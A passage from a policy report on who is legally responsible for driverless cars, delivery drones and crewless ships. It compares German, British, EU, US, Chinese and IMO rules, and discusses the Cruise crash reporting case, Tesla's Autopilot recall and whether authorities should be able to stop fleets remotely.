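Most of these provisions were not yet in force in June 2026, including the Act's sections on authorisation, operators and immunity. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. A provision in force since 1 January 2026 extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to its driving software. The rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section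 93*. Restrictions on marketing unauthorised cars as self-driving are due in January 2027.

A British driver therefore can't claim the immunity today. The Act shows how Parliament wants to divide responsibility, but not yet how well that division works.

### Rules addressed to the manufacturer

European Union law deals more with the vehicle than with people. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated driving systems. It covers vehicles that serve a fixed area or route, and cars that park themselves in prepared car parks. In May 2026 the German parliament's research service reported that such approvals were still available only for small series, up to 1,500 vehicles a year. When a member of the European Parliament asked about this limit in 2022, the Commission replied that making driverless vehicles safe was still technically difficult and that small numbers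 would let it gain experience before revising the rules.

The regulation recognises a "remote intervention operator", who may help the vehicle from outside but may not drive it. The software must keep performing the driving task. National law determines the legal consequences if the operator gives bad advice, so remote staff for the same approved vehicle can be in a different legal position in each country.

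The regulation UNECE has drawn up for automated driving systems takes a similar approach. The manufacturer must present a safety case and run a safety management system, an organised way of finding and reducing risks from design to retirement. After approval, it must collect data on how the vehicles behave in service and report safety problems. The regulation has two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. Both set out what a manufacturer must prove and leave compensation and punishment to each country.

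China is also placing its technical requirements on manufacturers, through a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Its best-known liability rules are local. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation makes the driver liable if there is one. If a fully autonomous car has no driver, its owner or manager pays and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. This resembles the German arrangement, but Shenzhen has no equivalent of the technical supervisor.

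In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving, so no national law names a responsible party. A 2017 Texas law makes the owner of the automated driving system its operator under traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car. California gives that role to whoever caused the system to engage, if the driver's seat is empty. It also requires a driverless car to have a communication link to a remote operator.

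NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from safety standards that assume a human driver, and in July 2026 it granted exemptions for cars without steering wheels. These federal exemptions specify what equipment a car may lack, but not who is legally responsible for a crash. Bills pending in Congress would introduce federal rules for remote staff.

### Who has to keep the evidence

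Naming a responsible party achieves little if nobody can reconstruct what happened. The rules differ on who must keep the record and whether it includes the remote worker's actions.

| Rules | Who keeps the data | What they must keep |
|---|---|---|
| German Level 4 law | Keeper | Position, speed, software version, latency, manoeuvres that the supervisor released and commands sent from outside. The keeper must save them when the supervisor intervenes and after crashes and near misses |
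| German remote-driving ordinance | Keeper | A set list of operating data, which authorities and people with legal claims can demand |
| British Act | Self-driving entity and operator | Whatever the government's regulations require once they exist |
| California | Manufacturer, through a recorder in the car | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, for three years |

California's rule would preserve what the car sensed. It doesn't expressly cover the facts that matter most after a crash like the one below: what a remote adviser saw on her screen, the question the car sent her and what she replied.

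German law covers commands sent from outside the vehicle, but it makes the keeper responsible for storing the data, and the keeper didn't design the car and may not understand what is stored. The 2021 law partly addresses this. The text agreed in committee at the Bundestag requires the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that the keeper can store the required data. But a bus company with a complete log may still need the developer's help to find out why the software accepted a dangerous manoeuvre, and the developer has little reason to help if the answer would cost it money.

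### One crash under three laws

Suppose a robotaxi with a passenger in the back stops at roadworks and queries a remote adviser about whether the lane ahead is open. She looks at one camera view, misses a worker crouching behind a barrier, and answers yes. The software detects no obstacle either, so the car drives on and breaks the worker's leg. A fleet operator owns the car and employs the adviser, while a separate developer makes the software.

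In Germany, the worker claims from the fleet operator's insurer. He has to show that the car injured him, but not that the adviser or the software made a mistake. The insurer can then claim against the developer. It has a promising argument, because the law requires the car to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody. But the research service notes that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. A revised EU directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, should make these claims easier to win, because it expressly treats software as a product and lightens the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

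If the adviser was acting as technical supervisor, German prosecutors could also investigate her for negligently causing an injury. They couldn't charge the company that employs her, because German criminal law applies only to human beings, but the authorities could fine it.

The British version of the case assumes that the whole Act is in force. Here too an insurer pays first, under a 2018 law, and then recovers the money from whoever was liable, according to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars*. The Act doesn't protect the adviser, because it gives immunity only to a person inside the vehicle, but it doesn't make her the driver either. Prosecutors would have to rely on the general criminal law, and a careless answer that leads to a broken leg may not be an offence.

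The two companies face greater legal risk. A car commits a "traffic infraction" under the Act if it does something that would be an offence with a human in control. Driving into a visible worker would probably count as careless driving, and so as an infraction. The government can legally restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction, without the developer's consent. The fleet operator would have to explain why its adviser looked at only one camera, and the developer would have to explain why its software needed her to look.

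In California, the worker has to build his own case. He can argue that the adviser was careless, and if so, her employer is normally liable for what she did at work. He can also argue that the software was defective, which wouldn't require proving that the developer was careless. A jury could divide the blame, as one did between George McGee and Tesla in Florida. The state requires the manufacturer to have $5 million of cover, so there should be money to pay him, but he might wait years for it. Under rules that took effect in 2026, the police can send the company a notice of the violation.

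If the adviser instead steers the car past the barrier herself, German law treats her as the driver and presumes that she was at fault. She then has to prove that she took proper care, even though the worker's injury and the adviser's mistake of looking at only one camera are the same as before. If she was working from Manila, the journey was also illegal from the start.

### One company or a named human?

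The main argument for holding a company responsible is that it is better able to prevent the next crash. Even a very good adviser, one who is right 9,999 times in 10,000, will be wrong about once every 14 shifts if she answers 700 questions a shift. Punishing her for the error that injures somebody won't change that rate much. Her employer can reduce it by showing her both camera views, asking for a second opinion near roadworks or giving her more time, and the developer can reduce it by making the car ask fewer questions whose answers it can't check.

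An injured person shouldn't have to work out which of several firms wrote the faulty code before anyone pays his medical bills. Germany handles this better than Britain has handled any other part of the field so far, because Germany's compensation rule is simple and already in force. The rule's weakness is that the vehicle's keeper pays first, despite not controlling the software. If insurers can't recover the money from developers, the developers have less reason to fix the fault, though they are best able to do so.

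A company can't go to prison, however, and a large one may treat fines and compensation as a cost of doing business. Supporters of individual responsibility can also argue that somebody must be able to stop an unsafe car, and that a supervisor with a legal duty of her own and an off switch is better placed to do so than an employee following a script. But she may take the blame for decisions made above her, as Rafaela Vasquez did after the crash in Tempe. Individual responsibility is fair only if the person had the information, time and power to act differently, and an adviser with a few seconds and a narrow camera view often has none of these.

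The British Act offers a way to hold individuals responsible for decisions they had time to consider. Suppose a fleet operator's tests showed that its advisers misread roadworks once in 100 questions, but it told the government the figure was once in 10,000. Giving false information that bears on safety is an offence even if nobody gets hurt, with a maximum sentence of five years. If the concealed risk then leads to a death or serious injury, the maximum is 14 years. The government can require the company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits the five-year offence, that person does too, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions.

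It is better for the threat of prison to fall on the manager who signs a safety report than on the adviser, because the manager has weeks to check the report and can refuse to sign it. The threat also supports everything else that depends on companies' data, from safety cases to monthly reports.

The Act requires the nominated individual to consent, but doesn't itself require her to be senior. A company could choose a junior compliance officer with no power to correct the figures, and senior managers would share the guilt only if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. The government could close this loophole in the regulations it has yet to write, by requiring the nominated individual to have the authority to take the cars off the road.

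## Can a public authority stop a fleet?

A public authority has the legal power to order a company to take its driverless cars off the road, but it usually can't send the cars a command itself, so it relies on the company to stop them. This works only if the authority finds out that something is wrong and the company carries out the order.

### From an order to a stopped car

The authority first has to learn of a danger, often from the company's own reports. It then needs legal grounds to act and enough evidence to defend its decision if the company contests it. Once the order arrives, the company must follow the same steps as in any other revocation, from identifying the affected cars to confirming that the order has taken effect in each one.

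Officials can see for themselves whether robotaxis are still running on the streets, but it is harder to tell whether a company has disabled one function in cars that people still drive.

Honest reporting matters most at the start of this chain. The authority will soon notice if a company ignores an order, but it may never give the order if the company leaves a fact out of a report.

### What Cruise told the authorities

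Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light near Market and Fifth Streets and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, according to KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet.

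The car pulled over, which is normally sensible after a minor collision, because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and hadn't detected the woman underneath. Courthouse News reported a speed of about 7 mph, at which a car covers 20 feet in two seconds, too little time for any remote worker or official to intervene.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call but didn't mention the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. They tried to show a video that included the dragging, but that part failed to play. In the afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form required a description of events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but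 did not correct the report then or in a further report ten days after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, had a similar meeting with Cruise on 3 October. The DMV said the footage Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped. It said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging before the meetings with officials. It also found that Cruise's staff had planned to show the video without commentary, and that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it.

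On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and passenger service with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in California and, two days later, in the rest of the country.

The DMV acted 22 days after the crash. It did not have the full video for the first 11 days, and it spent the next 11 deciding what to do. Cruise complied almost immediately, so a faster way of stopping the cars would have made little difference.

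In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). The new version kept a car still after certain crashes in which the old one would have pulled over. Cruise estimated that the old software could have caused a similar crash with a serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles, so an honest description of one crash was more useful than ordinary crash statistics, which would probably have missed the fault.

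By January 2024, the US Justice Department was investigating Cruise (Liedtke, 2024). In June, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, and in September NHTSA imposed its $1.5 million penalty and required a plan for better reporting. In November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. The admission went further than the company's own inquiry, in which Quinn Emanuel had not found that employees set out to deceive officials.

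These payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had invested in the business. Losing the permits harmed the business far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

### California's rules of April 2026

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules give the police and emergency services more direct ways to reach a company, and the DMV more options short of suspending a permit.

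In 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). Since 1 July 2026 an officer in California has been able to issue the company a "notice of noncompliance" for a traffic offence. The officer can leave it in the car with the registration papers, and may tell the remote operator that it is coming (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's driving was dangerous.

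The notice carries no fine, but it starts a review that can end in restrictions on the permit. Waymo's parking record suggests that this may be a stronger incentive than a fine. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) puts the fines since January 2025 at nearly $1 million, or about $120 a ticket. Tickets rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in the first half of 2026. Waymo's service was also growing, so the increase doesn't show that its cars park worse than before, but the fines have not kept the number of tickets down.

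California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the detailed duties towards emergency services. For light driverless cars, the company must staff a dedicated telephone line so that somebody who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds. An official beside the car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice device. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. A fire department can easily test the new 30-second limit at a quiet time, but the result would be weak evidence of how quickly the company would answer during another blackout.

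Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to send this instruction to its fleet, but the rule sets no deadline for the last car to leave. Jacobs overstates the rule by writing that companies must be able to move their cars out within two minutes. At 25 mph a car covers more than 0.8 miles in that time, so it could drive into an emergency before the instruction reaches it. A car stuck behind a fire engine may not be able to leave at all.

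California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of these areas after commenters argued that the draft went beyond the 2024 state law it was based on. Officials also have to arrange access in advance. Once an agency gives notice that it wants to send such messages, a company has 30 business days to provide what the agency needs, so an agency that gave notice on 1 July might have waited until mid-August.

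California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for remote staff, which also apply to commercial services. Remote assistants must have training and certification for each type of request they answer. They must also be able to immobilise the car or bring it to a controlled stop in its lane, so they must have a stop command even if they can't steer. They need "a valid driver's license", but the article doesn't specify which country must issue it. Remote drivers need a DMV permit and three years with a clean enough driving record. Companies must also give the DMV their average and maximum latency, which several companies did not give Senator Markey.

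Under the new rules, if the DMV considers a full suspension unnecessary, it can limit the number of cars or the area, hours or weather in which they run, or require a person on board. Before these rules, in August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed.

The authority must normally give 30 days' notice. It can act at once if a company has misrepresented safety information or if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the order stays in force meanwhile. Reducing a fleet's size is easier to justify on early evidence than shutting the fleet down, so officials may be willing to do it sooner.

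The new rules only partly fix the problem that delayed regulators in the Cruise case. The DMV can now require a company to hand over video and report every similar incident, and can suspend its permit if it fails to respond. But the compulsory data recorder has to cover only the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's car dragged the woman after the collision, so a recorder that met the minimum might have missed the dragging. Extending the requirement to a minute after the car first stops would close this gap at little cost.

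There is little evidence yet of how the rules work in practice. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that in July 2026, the month many of the rules took effect, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. The incidents behind that warning happened too early to count against the new rules. The most useful evidence would be how long the last car took to leave the area after each geofencing message. The DMV's quarterly reports on immobilised cars will help, but they don't measure that time.

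### A recall without a trip to the garage

In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must by law correct the safety defect free of charge, whether a mechanic replaces a part or the manufacturer sends an over-the-air update. The manufacturer files a report on the defect, chooses a remedy and notifies owners. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually agree to one first. The agency doesn't approve the remedy in advance.

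The recall of Tesla's Autopilot in December 2023 is the most important test of this process for driver assistance. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas with Autopilot on hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 in which misuse or the design of the controls appeared to play a part. At least 14 people died in those 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

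The alleged defect was in how the car kept its driver involved. NHTSA believed the controls on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to recall just over 2 million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States.

Tesla's recall update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla began sending the update at about the time it filed the recall. This was faster than garage visits, but it did not shorten the investigation, which had taken 28 months.

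In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked. Updated cars had since crashed, and the agency's own tests of them had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA soon cited 20 crashes in updated cars. These crashes alone don't prove that the remedy failed, because some would happen even if it worked. The agency asked Tesla for data that could settle the question, including how often drivers received warnings before and after the update. The inquiry was still open in late 2025.

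Both companies carried out their recalls through software updates, but Cruise's fix was much easier to verify. Engineers can put a dummy under a car and check that the car stays still. Tesla's fix had to change how 2 million drivers behave over months, and drivers get used to warnings. For a recall like Tesla's, the share of cars with the new software shows only that the update arrived. NHTSA should agree with the manufacturer beforehand on how much drivers' attention has to improve, and by when, so that neither can change the target later.

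### What Europe can withdraw

A California permit covers the running of a fleet, while a European type approval covers a design. Withdrawing the approval prevents the manufacturer from selling new cars under it, but cars already on the road don't automatically have to stop.

Regulation (EU) 2018/858 gives authorities further powers over those cars. If a national authority finds a serious risk, it must require the manufacturer to correct it without delay. If the manufacturer doesn't, the authority can order a recall or restrict sales and registrations in its own country. A provisional ban on sales works much like a suspension. The authority must tell the other member states and the European Commission about the measure. The Commission can then extend it to the whole EU or have it lifted.

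Only the authority that granted an approval can withdraw it. Another country can refuse to recognise an approval that it thinks breaks the rules, and if the two disagree, the Commission decides. This protects manufacturers from 27 conflicting judgments, but leaves the first decision to officials who would have to admit that their own approval was wrong.

| Power | What it targets | How quickly it can begin | Effect on cars already on the road |
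|---|---|---|---|
| California permit | A company's driverless service | At once for an imminent hazard; otherwise after 30 days' notice | The company must stop or limit the service |
| US recall | A safety defect | When the manufacturer agrees, often after a long investigation | The manufacturer must repair them; owners can usually keep driving |
| EU approval | A vehicle or system design | After an assessment, faster if the risk is serious | None from withdrawal alone; an authority can also order a recall |

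The best-known European case, Volkswagen's diesel cars, predates the current law. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. European authorities had approved the cars, and researchers in the United States exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. In October 2015 Germany's federal motor authority rejected Volkswagen's plan for a voluntary repair and ordered it to recall 2.4 million cars. Owners who refused the new software could lose their cars' registration.

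The authority had ample power over Volkswagen, as the DMV had over Cruise, but it had lacked a measurement that the company didn't control. EU law now requires authorities to test some cars already on sale, and lets the Commission fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle. For a fleet the size of Cruise's, the maximum fine would be €28.5 million.

### Should authorities have a stop command of their own?

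Some police forces have wanted to be able to stop cars remotely for years. In 2014 the civil liberties group Statewatch published plans by a European network of police technology specialists to build remote stopping into all new cars. The EU never made it compulsory. Driverless cars revive the idea, because there may be nobody inside to obey a police officer. Tsipursky wants regulators to require evidence that authorised people have a reliable way to intervene.

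California already gives police and firefighters some power to stop autonomous cars. If a car has an override system, the company must let them use it to stop or move the car, and must train them to use it. The rule doesn't require every car to have such a system, though the DMV's announcement might give that impression.

A direct command to the fleet would be most valuable if a company refused to act, went bankrupt or lost control of its servers to an attacker. It would also not depend on the company's view of the evidence, which matters because the company loses money when the fleet stops. It would have made almost no difference in the Cruise case, because officials could already stop the cars but lacked facts.

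Stopping many cars suddenly is also dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that caused trouble by stopping. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked narrow streets. In Austin, cars that had pulled over because of severe weather partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. These incidents show that an official who stops a fleet also needs to know where the cars are. The collection can't show how often stopped cars cause trouble, because it includes only reported incidents.

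An immediate stop is worth the risk only for a severe fault, as is also true when a developer switches off a function in moving cars. For an authority, the decision also depends on how quickly the company would act by itself. Waymo's fleet covers about 38,000 kilometres an hour on average. Suppose, using invented injury rates, that 1,000 cars are moving and one sudden stop in 10,000 injures somebody. Stopping them all would then cause 0.1 injuries on average. If the fault injures one person per million kilometres, an immediate stop is better only if the company would otherwise take more than two and a half hours to bring the cars in safely. If it injures one person per 10,000 kilometres, the limit is about a minute and a half.

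The risk of error and abuse depends on who can send the command. Each additional user makes the system more useful locally but harder to protect. California has hundreds of police agencies, and its definition of an emergency official also includes dispatchers and firefighters. An official could enter the wrong street or use the command to keep people away from a protest. An attacker who stole one agency's password could block roads across a city.

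The best design would limit what each official can do. A dispatcher could close a few streets for an hour, and the company's computers would pass the order to the cars automatically, without waiting for an employee. An order to stop an entire fleet would need approval from two senior officials, and would normally require cars to finish their trips, or safely cut them short, before parking. Stopping cars where they are would require a separate emergency order. The system would record every command, and a court or independent reviewer would later review how the broadest ones were used.

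This still relies on the company's servers, so it wouldn't help if an attacker controlled them. Cars could carry a second receiver that accepts signed orders only from the authority, but that receiver would be another target and would have to keep working for years without regular use. The receiver is probably worth building first for large driverless fleets, where one attack or one failed company could leave thousands of cars running. A privately owned car with a driver usually doesn't need one, because the driver can brake.

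## Who is in command of a drone or a ship with no crew on board?

Aviation and shipping have traditionally put one person in charge, the pilot in command of an aircraft or the master of a ship. Both roles developed with that person on board, looking after a single craft. A drone company or shipping line may now want one person in an office to look after many.

### What a commander may decide

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give her the final say over its operation. In an emergency she may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The master of a ship has similar authority. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, neither the owner nor anybody else may stop the master from taking a decision she judges necessary to protect life or the marine environment, such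 as turning back because of a storm.

A commander's authority makes sense because she usually knows more about the situation than anyone else and will suffer with everyone on board if she gets it wrong. Someone watching 20 drones from an office doesn't share the physical danger. She may know little about any one of them until an alarm sounds, and two may require her attention at once.

US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, avoid the problem by keeping the job close to a traditional pilot's. Each flight has a remote pilot in command, who may fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The pilot or a network of observers must also keep the drone in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this requirement seriously limits drone use after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

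### From a pilot to a company

In August 2025 the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposed separate rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The new Part 108 would replace a patchwork of waivers and exemptions, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and take off from fixed sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

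Part 108 was still a proposal on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the FAA had until 7 December to issue the final rule, which the White House's regulatory review office had been examining since 10 July. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, says the final rule will closely follow what the public has already seen. He says it was delayed partly because the department did not want to tie it to technology that may soon be out of date.

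Under the proposal, an operator would need a permit for lower-risk work and a certificate for larger or faster drones, or bigger fleets. The FAA would grant a certificate only after a thorough review. A certified company would have to run a safety management system and fill two positions. The *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including adequate staff training. *Flight coordinators* would oversee the flights.

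Neither would need a pilot's licence, because the proposal contains no pilot certification requirement, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes. The company would train people for their particular roles. This suits the work, since someone who supervises automated deliveries has little use for many of a pilot's skills. But it also removes one of the FAA's ways of enforcing the rules. The agency can suspend a careless pilot's certificate, which also stops her from flying for another company. A supervisor would have no certificate to suspend, so the FAA would have to act mainly against her employer.

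The company may be the better party to hold responsible, as with robotaxis, because it decides how many drones each coordinator has to watch. Shifting responsibility this way is less convincing if the company can overrule its operations supervisor. A pilot in command can refuse to take off, and the supervisor needs a similar power to ground the fleet.

### Intervention, lost links and reports

A person who intervenes on a highly automated drone usually orders it to hold, turn back or land, while the software keeps flying it. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that the FAA's proposed rule would in some circumstances let one supervisor oversee a whole fleet. It also reports that some experts found the rule's distinctions about supervision inconsistent.

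A drone that loses its link must stay in the air or come down, and its battery limits how long it can stay up. Under Part 108, manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet technical standards accepted by the FAA, so those standards would determine much of the detail on lost links. The FAA's 2022 criteria for a Matternet delivery drone show what such a standard can look like. If the link fails, the drone must immediately carry out a safe action chosen in advance, such as circling, landing or ending the flight. The manufacturer must also define how weak the link can get before remote control is no longer assured, and either the design or the flight manual must rule out takeoff below that level.

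The final rule will also cover record-keeping and information-sharing, according to FedScoop. Under Part 107, a pilot has to report an accident within ten days if it seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious, or does more than $500 of damage to other property. The FAA can't tell from those reports how often drones lose their links without hurting anyone. It would need a count of lost links and unplanned landings, along with the hours flown.

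The proposal would also require pilots of crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit, so the rule would probably work mostly by persuading owners to install transmitters, which make their aircraft fairly easy for drones to avoid. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026. AVweb reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

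### How many machines can one person supervise?

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the *fan-out*. In its simplest form it depends on two times:

fan-out = (time a machine can run alone + time it then needs from the person) ÷ time it needs from the person

If a drone runs alone for nine and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person could in theory handle 20 drones. But this assumes that no two drones need attention at the same time and that the person never pauses.

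Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how many autonomous vehicles one person can supervise. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves, and redirected them when urgent targets appeared, while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance drops sharply once a person is busy more than 70% of the time.

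In the example above, the 70% limit reduces the number of drones from 20 to 14. Even 14 is safe only if problems arise at different times. If a sudden storm makes all 14 drones request a decision at once, the last waits six and a half minutes, which may be longer than its battery lasts. Robotaxis in San Francisco faced the same kind of queue during the 2025 blackout.

The missile study can't be used to set a legal limit for delivery drones, because redirecting a missile is a narrower job than dealing with a failing motor over a school, and the participants knew they were in a simulation. One person can supervise many more machines by directing them in groups instead of individually. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of one commander during military field exercises with drones and ground robots. The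 commander completed the missions, but the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. The study tested one trained person whose purpose was to complete a mission, but a regulator would need to know how many people could notice and rescue a single drone in trouble.

### A master who may be ashore

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships. It took effect on 1 July, but countries don't have to apply it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO will develop a binding version in 2028, after a period of gathering experience, and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO plans only to work on the binding text in 2028, although The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*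 (2026) suggested that the code could become mandatory as early as that year.

According to *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026), an earlier IMO review left the master's legal role unresolved. The final text, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (IMO, 2026), keeps the role. Every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, whether software or a remote operator is running the ship. The master may work from a *remote operations centre*, a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions, but should be on board if anyone else is.

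Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time. Before taking over, a new master needs enough time to understand the ship's situation. The software can draw up a voyage plan, but shouldn't use or change it without the master's approval. The master should also be able to override the navigation system immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it.

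Some of a master's traditional duties are hard to perform from an office. International collision rules require a lookout by hearing as well as sight, but the code sets no specific standard for understanding sound signals or radio calls, according to a Maritime Executive report based on a February draft. Masters must also help people in distress. Under the code, a crewless ship should carry rescue equipment that people can use without a crew, and give survivors a way to talk to the remote centre. Read literally, though, the rule about persons on board would require the master to join the ship once any survivor was aboard. IMO could remove this conflict by exempting rescued people from the rule in the binding version of the code.

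The code doesn't limit how many ships a master can command. Its rule of one master per ship doesn't prevent one master from having several ships, and other provisions provide for centres that run more than one. A centre with several ships needs a separate staffing document for each ship and a joint watchkeeping plan. Every national administration that issued one of those documents must approve the plan. If a centre is approved for one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

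In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master with four ships would then have to hand the other three to someone else, who would need time to learn those ships' situation. A centre staffed for quiet days won't have that person available. The staffing documents therefore need to allow for emergencies, as the code recommends.

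### When the ship has to look after itself

The code calls a ship's capabilities and limits its *operational envelope*, which is much like the operational design domain of a car's driving system but covers the whole ship. Suppose a crewless ship loses a camera in fog. If its radar still lets it navigate safely, it is in a *degraded state* and can continue. If the fault takes it outside its envelope, it should enter a *fallback state*, which the designers have defined and assessed beforehand. If no fallback state can deal with the problem, people turn to contingency plans.

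A fallback state resembles a car's minimal risk condition, but the ship doesn't have to stop. It might slow down, hold its position or drop anchor. The code says that people ashore or the ship's own systems should be able to operate the anchor during a fallback state, but an anchor can't reach the bottom in mid-ocean. Depending on the risks, a ship may therefore need more than one independent fallback state available at all times. Slow reactions are often acceptable on an empty sea, but not in a harbour approach. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 2.4 kilometres in the six and a half minutes that the last drone waited.

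A ship may have to enter a fallback state if it loses its connection or if its remote centre is attacked. In an attack, there should be a way to isolate the centre and shut down its control of the ship, which then stays in the fallback state until the centre is secure or someone takes control from another place. This is a sensible defence against hijacking, but a legitimate master ashore can lose all control of her ship while remaining responsible for it.

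The code calls for a complete record that includes remote operations and automated decisions, so investigators should be able to reconstruct what happened. Ships should store this data for at least 30 days and provide it to authorities on request. A voyage between Asia and Europe can take longer than that, so a ship that kept data for only 30 days could arrive without the record of its first days at sea. Tesla reports to the Dutch authority every month, but ships supply their data on request, which makes it more useful for explaining an accident than for spotting a pattern before one.

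### Must a named human always be able to intervene?

| Machine and rules | Who is responsible for its operation | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone, current US rules | One pilot in command | The pilot must be able to direct the drone |
| Drone, proposed Part 108 | The company, through its operations supervisor | Flight coordinators oversee flights; the supervisor need not be watching |
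| Ship, IMO code | One master at a time | The master should have the means to intervene, on board or ashore |
| Driverless car, Germany | The keeper, with a human technical supervisor | The supervisor must be able to switch the car off |
| Driverless car, British Act | A licensed company | The company must respond to problems |

Road law differs between countries. Germany, like the IMO, requires a human with power over the individual machine, while Britain comes closer to Part 108 by making a company responsible for organising the response. The IMO's master commands the whole voyage, whereas the German supervisor mainly helps when the car can't continue.

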